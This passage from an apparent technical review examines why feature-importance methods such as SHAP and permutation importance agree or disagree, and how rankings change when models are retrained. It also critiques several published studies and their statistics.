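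In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7%. They often gave general reasons, such as a method's theory or how recently it had appeared (33%), or its suitability for tabular data (23%). Another 32% of the reasons were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition. Matching intuition is a risky criterion if the explanation is meant to show whether the model does something unexpected.

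Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. From this small sample, it seems that people often choose an explanation method by reputation.

### SHAP and permutation importance on employee data

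Wang, Mao and colleagues compared global feature rankings in *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*. They used a public IBM dataset of 1,470 fictional employees, some of whom had left the company. They converted each category, such as a job role, into its own yes/no column, which gave 52 features. They trained boosted trees on this data with LightGBM, a library similar to XGBoost. They then computed permutation importance from the fall in accuracy, and mean absolute SHAP values with both versions of TreeSHAP.

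| Rankings compared | Shared in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Permutation and interventional SHAP | 4 |
| Permutation and path-dependent SHAP | 3 |
| Interventional and path-dependent SHAP | 2 |
| Two random rankings (average) | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues treat the permutation ranking as correct and conclude that interventional SHAP is the better setting for this model. In the top ten, the evidence for this is one additional feature shared with the permutation ranking. Two random rankings of 52 features share at least three of their top ten 29% of the time and at least four 8% of the time.

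The permutation ranking is also a doubtful standard. Its top ten includes the employee number, which is presumably just an identifier. Wang and colleagues say they used held-out data, which would be about 294 records, so one extra error changes the accuracy by 0.34 percentage points. With so few records, chance could easily put an irrelevant feature in the top ten.

They give a more specific argument about satisfaction with the working environment, which ranked second by permutation importance, third by interventional SHAP and 27th by path-dependent SHAP. They think the path-dependent version shifted credit from this feature, which the trees used early, to three correlated job roles that the trees used later. But the correlations they report between those roles and low satisfaction are only 0.011 to 0.013, and two unrelated features in a dataset of this size could easily have a correlation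 of 0.026 in either direction. The path-dependent version also does not always favor later splits. In the earlier example of two trees that compute AND, it gave more credit to the feature that came first.

The two SHAP rankings had only age and overtime in common, about what chance would produce. Both rankings explain the same trees, so a difference this large is a reason to check the software settings before attributing it to correlated features.

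Agreement was much better across the top 20 features, of which interventional SHAP and permutation importance shared 15, against 7.7 expected by chance. Some of this agreement probably comes from features that the model hardly used, which both methods would rank near the bottom. The overlap was 15 whether Wang and colleagues explained 100 records or all 1,470, and they took this as a sign that 100 were enough for a stable SHAP ranking. This is weak evidence, because the order within the top 20 could change, or one shared feature could replace another, without changing the count.

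### SHAP, permutation and built-in scores on vaccine data

In *ShapG*, Zhao, Liu and Parilina (2025) trained a LightGBM model and a neural network on survey data about who received the H1N1 flu vaccine, with 35 features. For each model they list one ranking as "SHAP" and another as "SamplingSHAP", which estimates Shapley values by sampling. They compared these rankings with built-in importance for LightGBM and permutation importance for the network.

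| Model | Rankings compared | Shared in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | SHAP and built-in importance | 1 |
| LightGBM | SHAP and SamplingSHAP | 5 |
| Neural network | SHAP and permutation importance | 3 |
| Neural network | SamplingSHAP and permutation importance | 4 |
| Neural network | SHAP and SamplingSHAP | 3 |
| Two random rankings (average) | | 0.7 |

For the neural network, SHAP and permutation importance agree well beyond chance, since random rankings share three or more of their top five features only 1.4% of the time. They also agree with each other as well as the two SHAP rankings do.

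For LightGBM, by contrast, the two SHAP rankings share all of their top five, so the conflict with built-in importance is unlikely to be noise. The built-in score ranked region, occupation, industry and age group highest. SHAP ranked health insurance and a doctor's recommendation of the vaccine highest, and neither was in the built-in top ten. This looks like the bias towards features with many values that Strobl and colleagues found in impurity importance. If Zhao and colleagues used LightGBM's default score, which counts splits, the bias is easy to explain. A tree can split on region or occupation many times along one path, but on a yes/no question only once.

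The same paper also reports close agreement on a dataset of Boston house prices, a regression problem with 13 features. For a neural network, SHAP and permutation importance listed the same seven top features, with only the second and third swapped. For LightGBM, SHAP and built-in importance agreed on the first two features and on six of the top seven.

Zhao and colleagues' method, ShapG, scores sets of features by predictive performance and considers only features linked by strong correlations. Its fast version gives equal weight to all the sets it considers, so its scores are not strictly Shapley values. On the LightGBM vaccine model, ShapG and SHAP ranked the same four features highest, but in a different order.

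### Why a correlation of 0.9 can be unsurprising

Some of the highest reported correlations come from Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. Functional ANOVA splits a model's output into a main effect for each feature and separate terms for interactions. Ferrere and colleagues ranked features by the average absolute size of their main effects and compared this ranking with mean absolute SHAP. They used TreeSHAP for XGBoost models, and both KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) for neural networks. The table gives Spearman's correlations:

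| Dataset | Features | TreeSHAP | KernelSHAP | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 8 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Census Income | 14 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Electrical Grid | 12 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Pima Diabetes | 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mean | | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

These correlations are far above chance, but the two definitions are similar. When features are independent, a SHAP value is the feature's main effect plus its share of each interaction, so in a model with few interactions the two are nearly equal. Ferrere and colleagues describe their models as highly additive. For the neural network on Census Income, main effects accounted for 94% of the variance in the predictions. High correlations therefore mostly confirm that the new estimator works. Ferrere and colleagues say that the correlations do not establish accuracy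 against a correct explanation, or that the local attributions are equivalent.

On the Electrical Grid data, all the methods divide the 12 features into the same three groups of four. For the neural network, KernelSHAP gives each feature about 12–14% of the total importance in the first group, 11–12% in the second and 1% in the third. By the formula above, the expected correlation would be 0.895 if the order within each group were random. The reported correlations for the neural network are 0.888 and 0.895, so there is no evidence that the methods agree on anything beyond the groups.

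The lowest correlation, 0.76 for TreeSHAP on Bike Sharing, comes entirely from one feature, apparently the day of the week. TreeSHAP ranks it third, with 9.9% of the total importance, and the main-effects method ranks it seventh, with 1.5%. The other features are in the same order in both rankings. A likely explanation is that the day matters mainly through its interaction with the hour, because people ride at different times on working days and at weekends. The main-effects method leaves that interaction out, while SHAP gives the day a share of it.

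Rank correlations also hide differences in the size of importance scores. On California Housing, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP rank all eight features in the same order for the same neural network, but KernelSHAP gives the third-ranked feature 19% of the total importance and DeepSHAP gives it 11%.

### What researchers have inferred from agreement

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, call agreement between methods "a practical indicator of explanation robustness". Their software shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME results for a random forest side by side, with counts of the trees' rules that use each range of a feature's values, and users judge the agreement by eye.

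In Kathirgamanathan and colleagues' first case study, a forest of 200 trees predicted whether applicants in the German Credit data were bad risks. All three attribution methods associated long loans, large loans and savings below 100 Deutschmarks with bad risk, and the rules generally supported this. The researchers treat patterns on which the methods agree as the best-supported conclusions, because they are less likely to come from the quirks of one method.

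This inference is only partly justified. If TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP explain the same output with the same background rows, they estimate the same numbers, so their agreement is a check on the software. LIME provides a more independent check, but it still queries the same forest. In several cases, including middle-aged and older applicants, TreeSHAP and LIME showed an effect while KernelSHAP was close to neutral. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues suggest that the effect of age is weaker or more sensitive to the method. The disagreement could also have arisen because the two SHAP programs had different settings or KernelSHAP sampled too few coalitions, in which case it would not be evidence about the effect of age.

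The forest also classified only 76% of the test cases correctly. About 70% of the applicants in this dataset are good risks, so always predicting a good risk would do nearly as well. The methods may agree about what the forest learned, but the forest is a limited guide to who repays a loan. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn that agreement does not make a model correct, fair or causally valid.

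Their second case study used a forest of 100 trees to classify 2,148 weather events by whether a weather model, real observations or both had detected ice in the clouds. The three attribution methods showed very similar patterns, but the rule counts often did not match them. For instance, the minimum height of an event appeared in many rules for all three classes but had little effect on the predictions. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues point out that a rule counts fully even if very few cases reach it. Split counts have the same weakness, so the disagreement here exposed a known fault in the rule counts. The agreement among the attribution methods should not be treated as three independent results against the rule counts, because those methods have much more in common with each other.

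All three specialists in an evaluation agreed that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction.

Zhao and colleagues draw a more practical conclusion from agreement between models instead of methods. They suggest that a doctor's recommendation, the perceived risk of H1N1 and health insurance could guide strategies to raise vaccination rates, because ShapG gave these features high importance in both the LightGBM model and the neural network. Agreement between two very different models makes it less likely that the ranking comes from a quirk of one of them. But both models learned from the same survey, and neither can be used to determine whether a doctor's recommendation persuades people or whether people who already want the vaccine are more likely to ask a doctor about it. A campaign to get more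 doctors to recommend the vaccine would work only if their recommendations persuade people.

### Checking whether two methods are comparable

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take a stricter view of such comparisons. They argue that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline and a way of altering the inputs. (For methods that add up gradients between a baseline and the case, they must also share the path.) If the methods differ in these respects, they calculate different quantities and there is no reason to expect them to agree. Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

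1. Check that both methods explain the same output and define the features in the same way.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's estimation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three checks find no mismatch.

Krishna and colleagues addressed the third step by increasing the number of samples until the explanations stabilized. Their comparisons fail the second step because gradients and Shapley values measure different things. Sarpong and Commey summarize the results of Krishna and colleagues as a median rank correlation below 0.5, but the main text of the original study reports a wide range of results and no overall median.

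The protocol covers only local attributions, so a comparison with permutation or built-in importance needs further checks. Both global scores should use the same rows, and the analyst should report the performance measure. In the employee data, job role became several yes/no columns, and shuffling only one of them can create an employee with two roles or none. It would be better to shuffle all the job-role columns together and to add up their SHAP values for each employee before averaging the absolute totals. A built-in score that belongs to individual trees or splits may have no counterpart in the other methods, and then no adjustment will make them fully comparable.

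Sarpong and Commey's principle helps prevent comparisons in which everything differs at once, but applied literally it would also rule out some of the most useful ones. Two exact Shapley calculations with the same output, value function and baseline must give identical results, so any disagreement between them can only indicate an error. A comparison that changes one known choice is more informative. For example, if marginal and conditional SHAP differ, the features must be dependent. On Bike Sharing, the day of the week stood out because only one of the two rankings included interactions.

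Agreement needs the same scrutiny, because people can produce it on purpose. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the SHAP setting that best matches permutation importance, but a match obtained this way is not independent support for either ranking. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) goes further, with a training method that lets developers control how much a model's explanations disagree. This may make the model easier to work with, but the resulting agreement is little evidence that the explanations are right.

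### How much agreement should change one's mind

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose SHAP ranks one of ten features first. Before seeing any other method, an analyst thinks there is a 60% probability, or odds of 1.5, that this feature really is the most important. She then computes permutation importance, which has a 70% chance of ranking the most important feature first. These numbers are invented for illustration.

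If SHAP is right, permutation importance agrees with it 70% of the time. If SHAP is wrong and the two methods make unrelated errors, they pick the same one of the nine wrong features 3.3% of the time (0.3/9). The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.033 = 21, so agreement raises the odds that SHAP is right from 1.5 to 31.5, and the probability from 60% to 97%.

But the two methods query the same model. If that model relies on a feature that leaked the answer, or on an identifier that happened to match the outcome in the sample, both methods may rank it first. Let *s* be the share of SHAP's errors that come from such shared faults, and suppose that a shared fault leads permutation importance to the same error 70% of the time. When SHAP is wrong, the two methods then agree with probability 0.7*s* + 0.033(1 − *s*), where 0.033 is the probability of agreement when the fault is not shared.

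| Share of errors with a shared cause | Likelihood ratio | Probability that SHAP is right, after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 | 97% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 86% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 74% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 65% |
| 100% | 1 | 60% |

When methods share even a modest fraction of their faults, their agreement loses most of its value as evidence. If they share 80%, disagreement is also weak evidence, lowering the probability only from 60% to 51%. A third method adds little if it has the same faults. For example, five methods that all query one overfitted model could agree perfectly and still be wrong about which features matter outside that model.

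The question determines which faults count as shared. If the employee number affects the staff-departure model's predictions, a ranking that puts it high is correct about the model. An engineer who wants to know what the model uses only has to consider shared faults in the methods themselves, such as a reliance on impossible combinations of features, so agreement can be fairly strong evidence. An employer who trained such a model on real records to find out why people leave would also have to consider any fault in the model or the data, so the same agreement would be much weaker evidence.

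## Experiments that retrain the model and check whether the ranking holds

When two features are interchangeable in the data, the trained model can end up relying on one of them by chance. SHAP, permutation importance and the built-in score may then all describe the model correctly and agree with one another, but their agreement isn't evidence of which feature matters in the data. An analyst can check whether a ranking arose by chance by retraining the model with a new random seed or new rows and ranking the features again.

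### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Suppose an outcome is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> plus noise, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.98. Model A has learned the score 1.5*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub>, and model B has learned the reverse. Each has a mean squared error only 0.01 higher than the best possible model, because *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are nearly the same number. The importance scores for model A are:

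| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Permutation importance | 4.5 | 0.5 |

All three measures put feature 1 well ahead. In model B they all put feature 2 ahead by the same margins.

Errors of this size are common. With a noise variance of 1 and 100 training rows, the difference between the two fitted coefficients has a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the difference between them in models A and B. With 10,000 rows, the standard deviation falls to 0.1. The scores would then be nearly equal, but which was larger would still depend on chance.

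Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film that recounts a crime from four conflicting points of view. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, define a Rashomon set as all the models whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best model's. Listing every member is usually infeasible, so they tuned 17 kinds of model on each of five datasets, kept the best three, and compared their SHAP values as the training set grew from 16 rows.

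On three of the datasets, the models' explanations moved closer to a consensus as the training set grew. Explanations from models trained on fewer than 128 rows varied widely. The other two datasets are less informative, since one was easy to predict from the start and the models for the other, German Credit, did hardly better than chance. The consensus was the average of the same models' explanations at the largest sample size, so some convergence towards it was to be expected. The similarity measure used the sizes of the SHAP values, so two features with nearly equal values could swap places in the ranking without affecting it much.

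### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this problem has no complete solution. They consider three properties that a user might want from a feature ranking:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
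- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

Their theorem assumes that, for some pair of features, training can produce one model that scores feature 1 higher and another that scores feature 2 higher. In the proof, a complete ranking must put one of the two first, say feature 1. A stable ranking must then put feature 1 first for the second model too, but that model scores feature 2 higher, so the ranking is not faithful to it. If the ranking puts feature 2 first, it is unfaithful to the first model.

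The proof does not depend on a particular model type or importance measure. Caraker and colleagues checked it in Lean, a proof-checking language, and its only assumption is the one about the two models. The main question is therefore when that assumption holds.

Symmetry is one sufficient condition. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them inside a model produces an equally accurate model with their importance scores swapped. If the training algorithm also treats the features alike and never gives them exactly equal scores, it favors each of them half the time, so any fixed order is wrong for half of the models. The claim that ranking such a pair is a coin flip rests on this argument.

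Two features must be both correlated and similarly important for their order to be close to random across retrained models, although the paper's abstract suggests that correlation is enough. On loan data from Lending Club, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never changed. It is unclear how much the features' importance must differ for the order to hold. For a simulated pair with a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9, one of the paper's tables gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

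The theorem also applies to conditional removal. Exact copies of a feature tie because they receive equal credit, but two features that are merely similar can still swap ranks from one model to the next.

### Bounds that depend on split counts

Caraker and colleagues also calculate how far apart the scores of two equally useful features can be. These results need much stronger assumptions than the theorem. For boosted trees, they assume that a feature's importance is proportional to its split count, and that whichever feature the first tree chooses takes most of the signal that the two share. If the correlation is *ρ*, the ratio of the two scores is then

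$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

This is 1.1 for a correlation of 0.3, and 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9. The split counts of real XGBoost models did not follow the formula closely:

| Tree depth | Ratio at correlation 0.3 | Ratio at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |

Proportionality was also only approximate. In models of a breast cancer dataset, SHAP importance per split had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.35 for trees with one split and 0.66 for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, so it should not be used to estimate the imbalance in a particular model, although a corrected version fits single-split trees fairly well. Lean can verify only that the formula follows from the assumptions, not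 that XGBoost satisfies them.

For random forests, they argue informally that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. That would make the scores more similar without making the ranking stable, since even a tiny difference puts one feature first.

### How often rankings flip on real data

The breast cancer dataset has 569 cases and 30 features of cell nuclei. Many of the features, such as radius, perimeter and area, are closely related. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on it and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP. They use "flip rate" both for the share of models that go against the majority order and for the share of pairs of models that disagree on the order. In either sense, a rate of about 50% means the order is effectively random.

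| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 (37%) had a flip rate above 10%, the paper's threshold for instability. But each new seed also changed which cases were in the training and test sets. When the researchers kept that split fixed, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable. That makes 23% the better estimate of how many pairs are unstable when someone retrains on the same records. A second team with a different sample would see something closer to 37%.

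Fixing the seed does not remove the problem. If XGBoost uses every row and every feature for each tree, the seed has no effect, and retraining on the same data produces identical models. When Caraker and colleagues used this setting and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs were still unstable.

Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees, with 380 unstable pairs (87%) across 20 networks. The researchers explained these networks with KernelSHAP, which adds sampling error. To measure that error, they also ran KernelSHAP 20 times on a single network. Only 47 pairs were unstable in that test, so most of the instability came from retraining.

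Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets to see how common the problem is. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Part of this difference is expected, because datasets with more features have more pairs, and a single unstable pair is enough for a dataset to be counted. That pair may also consist of two unimportant features, so the result does not show that the top feature changes in 68% of datasets.

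Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is just over the threshold. They do not allow for the opposite error. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold in 20 models. If a dataset has 20 such pairs and they are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one crosses. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

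### Permutation importance and other scores after retraining

Other importance measures were even less stable on the breast cancer data:

| Measure | Unstable pairs (of 435) |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 180 (41%) |
| Permutation importance | 396 (91%) |
| SAGE (approximate) | 401 (92%) |
| Score similar to Boruta | 411 (94%) |

Boruta compares each feature with shuffled copies of the features. Caraker and colleagues report a correlation rather than a count for gain, which is a built-in score. The pairwise test described below predicted flips in gain nearly as well as flips in SHAP. The correlation between the test statistic and the flip rate was −0.83 for gain and −0.89 for SHAP. Random numbers would give about −0.56, because the statistic and the flip rate come from the same scores.

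Caraker and colleagues suggest that SHAP is more stable because it averages over many coalitions. Another likely reason is that many of these features are redundant, so most permutation scores are close to zero, and small changes in the model or the test cases can reorder them. SHAP can still separate two such features if the model uses one more than the other.

Greater stability does not make SHAP more accurate. The flip rates under SHAP and permutation importance have a correlation of 0.46, which suggests that the same pairs tend to flip more often under both measures. The overlap in unstable pairs is weaker evidence of this. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable under SHAP, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance, but chance would give about 164, since 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance.

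These results suggest a simple check, which is to train two models and compare the SHAP ranking of the first with the permutation rankings of both. If the SHAP ranking agrees much better with the permutation ranking of its own model, the extra agreement comes from properties of that model that retraining does not reproduce. In the example of models A and B, the two measures agree perfectly within each model and disagree completely between models.

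### Models that predict the same class

Retraining experiments usually keep the same type of model, but *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) compared different types: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost (another boosting library), random forests and logistic regression. It used 24 datasets and included only test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, which were 68% of cases on average.

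For these cases, the SHAP rankings of two tree-based models had an average Spearman correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree-based model and logistic regression. Across 20 datasets, at least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of pairs of models, and 8.0% of pairs had none in common. When a tree model was paired with logistic regression, at least one of the top three differed in 87.6% of pairs.

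Six in ten pairs compared two tree-based models, so these figures imply that about 70% of those pairs differed too. The measure is strict, because a swap between third and fourth place counts as a difference. Two random rankings of 20 features would have the same top three less than one time in a thousand, so a match in 23% of pairs is far better than chance.

Thackshanaramana compared XGBoost and logistic regression on 200 people in census data for whom both models predicted the same income class. The top three SHAP features differed in 99.5% of cases. XGBoost's explanations emphasised marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression emphasised education, sex and age, so an auditor looking for sex discrimination could reach opposite conclusions from the two. Thackshanaramana calls the models "prediction-equivalent", but they agreed only on the class. If they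 had given the same probability for every possible input, their SHAP values for that probability under marginal removal would have been identical. The finding still matters to someone who receives only a decision.

The type of model may not cause the whole gap. The study used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and these methods can differ in how they remove features and in whether they explain probabilities or log-odds. With LIME, which treats every model the same way, the gap between the two average correlations shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, although this test used only five datasets. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear approximations, but differences in the SHAP settings could also explain it. Logistic regression was also slightly less accurate, at 79% compared with 82–83% for the other models.

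In a second experiment with fixed training and test rows, XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. Thackshanaramana concludes that training variation explains none of the gap. But the study used default settings, under which XGBoost does not sample rows or features, so the models with different seeds were probably identical. Separately trained neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.55.

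### Testing whether two features really differ

Significance tests for importance rankings predate these studies. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) tests whether the top feature is really more important than every feature below it, then repeats the test for the second feature, and so on until a test fails. The features that pass are in the correct order with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In more than a quarter of single predictions by a neural network on German Credit, the test could not confirm even the top feature at the 95% level.

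The method also estimates how many samples are needed to separate two features. It uses the earlier formula for a single attribution, *z*²σ²/*e*², but *e* is now the gap between the two attributions and σ² is the sum of their variances. If the attributions are 0.05 and 0.04, and both variances are 0.1, each feature needs about 7,700 samples for a 5% error rate (*z* = 1.96).

These tests deal with sampling error on a fixed model. More samples would strengthen the evidence that model A relies on feature 1, but they would not reveal that model B relies on feature 2. A test that covers retraining has to treat each trained model as one observation.

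Caraker and colleagues use such a test. The analyst trains *M* models and records the difference between the two features' importance scores in each one. If the differences have an average of *d̄* and a standard deviation of *s*, the test statistic is

$$Z=\frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

Taking the difference between the two features' scores within each model matters because correlated features often split credit, so one score tends to be low when the other is high. Treating the scores as independent would understate the variation in that difference.

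Suppose feature A has an average importance of 0.53 over 25 models and feature B has 0.48. The per-model differences average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then *Z* = 0.05/(0.10/5) = 2.5, which is above the usual threshold of 1.96, so A is more important on average. With the same average and standard deviation from only five models, *Z* would be 1.1 and the difference would not be significant.

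Even when the result is significant, a single model can give the wrong order. In this example the average difference is half a standard deviation. If the differences are normally distributed, about 31% of single models will rank B first, and two new models will give different orders about 43% of the time.

Caraker and colleagues blur this distinction when they take a *Z* of 1.96 to mean a flip rate of about 2.5% or less. By their formula, the flip rate for single models is the share of a normal distribution below −*Z*/√*M*, which is about 35% when *Z* is 1.96 and *M*, the number of models, is 25. The 2.5% is roughly the chance that the average of another 25 models would reverse the order. A flip rate of 2.5% for single models would require a *Z* of 9.8.

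The threshold also needs adjusting when there are few models or many features. With only five models, the estimate of the standard deviation is so rough that a threshold of 1.96 would separate two equally important features 12% of the time. A threshold of 2.78 would restore the 5% error rate. With 30 features there are 435 pairs, so if all the features were equally important, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 22 false differences.

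A screen that needs only one model takes less compute. It compares how many of the model's trees use each feature and flags pairs with similar counts. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 flagged pairs were unstable, but the screen missed 73% of the unstable pairs, so a pair it doesn't flag may still be unstable.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

The simplest remedy for unstable rankings is to average each feature's importance over many retrained models. Caraker and colleagues call their version DASH. Averaging over *M* models divides the variance by *M*, so if the average difference between two features is Δ and its standard deviation is σ, the number of models needed to keep the chance of a reversed order below 5% is

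$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

In the example above, this gives 11 models. For worst perimeter and worst area, where the difference is only about 0.15 standard deviations, it gives 120. The experiment shows how slow the improvement can be:

| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 45% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

The last figure is probably an artifact, because the researchers had trained only 50 models and every average of 50 would have used the same ones. According to the formula, about 14% of averages over 50 new models would still reverse the order.

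Averaging worked better in simulations with groups of correlated features. With 25 models, the flip rate within groups fell from 16–19% to 3–4%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model did not help. A method that ranked two features only if their confidence intervals did not overlap had flip rates of 0.2–3.1%, but it left nearly half the pairs unranked.

If two features are exactly equal in importance, more averaging won't produce a stable order. Their averages get closer together, but one will almost always be slightly higher by chance. Caraker and colleagues get exact ties by assuming a balanced set of models, in which each feature has the leading role equally often. Real sets are rarely balanced, so the analyst needs a test to decide which features to report as tied.

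Ties can make it impossible to rank the features in a single list. Suppose three features have average importances of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42, and every difference has a standard error of 0.03. The test separates the first feature from the third, but not the second from either. The analyst therefore has to report which pairs are in a known order. A tie means only that the test found no difference, which will be the case for most pairs when there are few models. For closely related features such as perimeter and area, reporting the importance of the group may be more useful.

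The main drawback is training time. Training 25 models takes about 25 times as long as training one, which is easy for small boosted trees but may be impossible for a large neural network. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and training more only if some pairs remain unclear, which they estimate would take about 12 models on average. But repeated testing raises the error rate, as Goldwasser and Hooker point out, so this plan needs stricter thresholds or fresh models for each test.

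An averaged ranking also describes the whole set of models rather than any one of them. In a simulation of loan applications, for 43% of refused applicants the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the researchers used. Caraker and colleagues recommend giving applicants the averaged explanation, which is stable. This seems wrong if only one of the models was used for the decision, because the feature ranked highest on average may be one that this model hardly used. The applicant needs an explanation of the model used in her case, and a warning that the main reason might have been different with another equally accurate model. The average is the better choice for a scientist who studies default in general.
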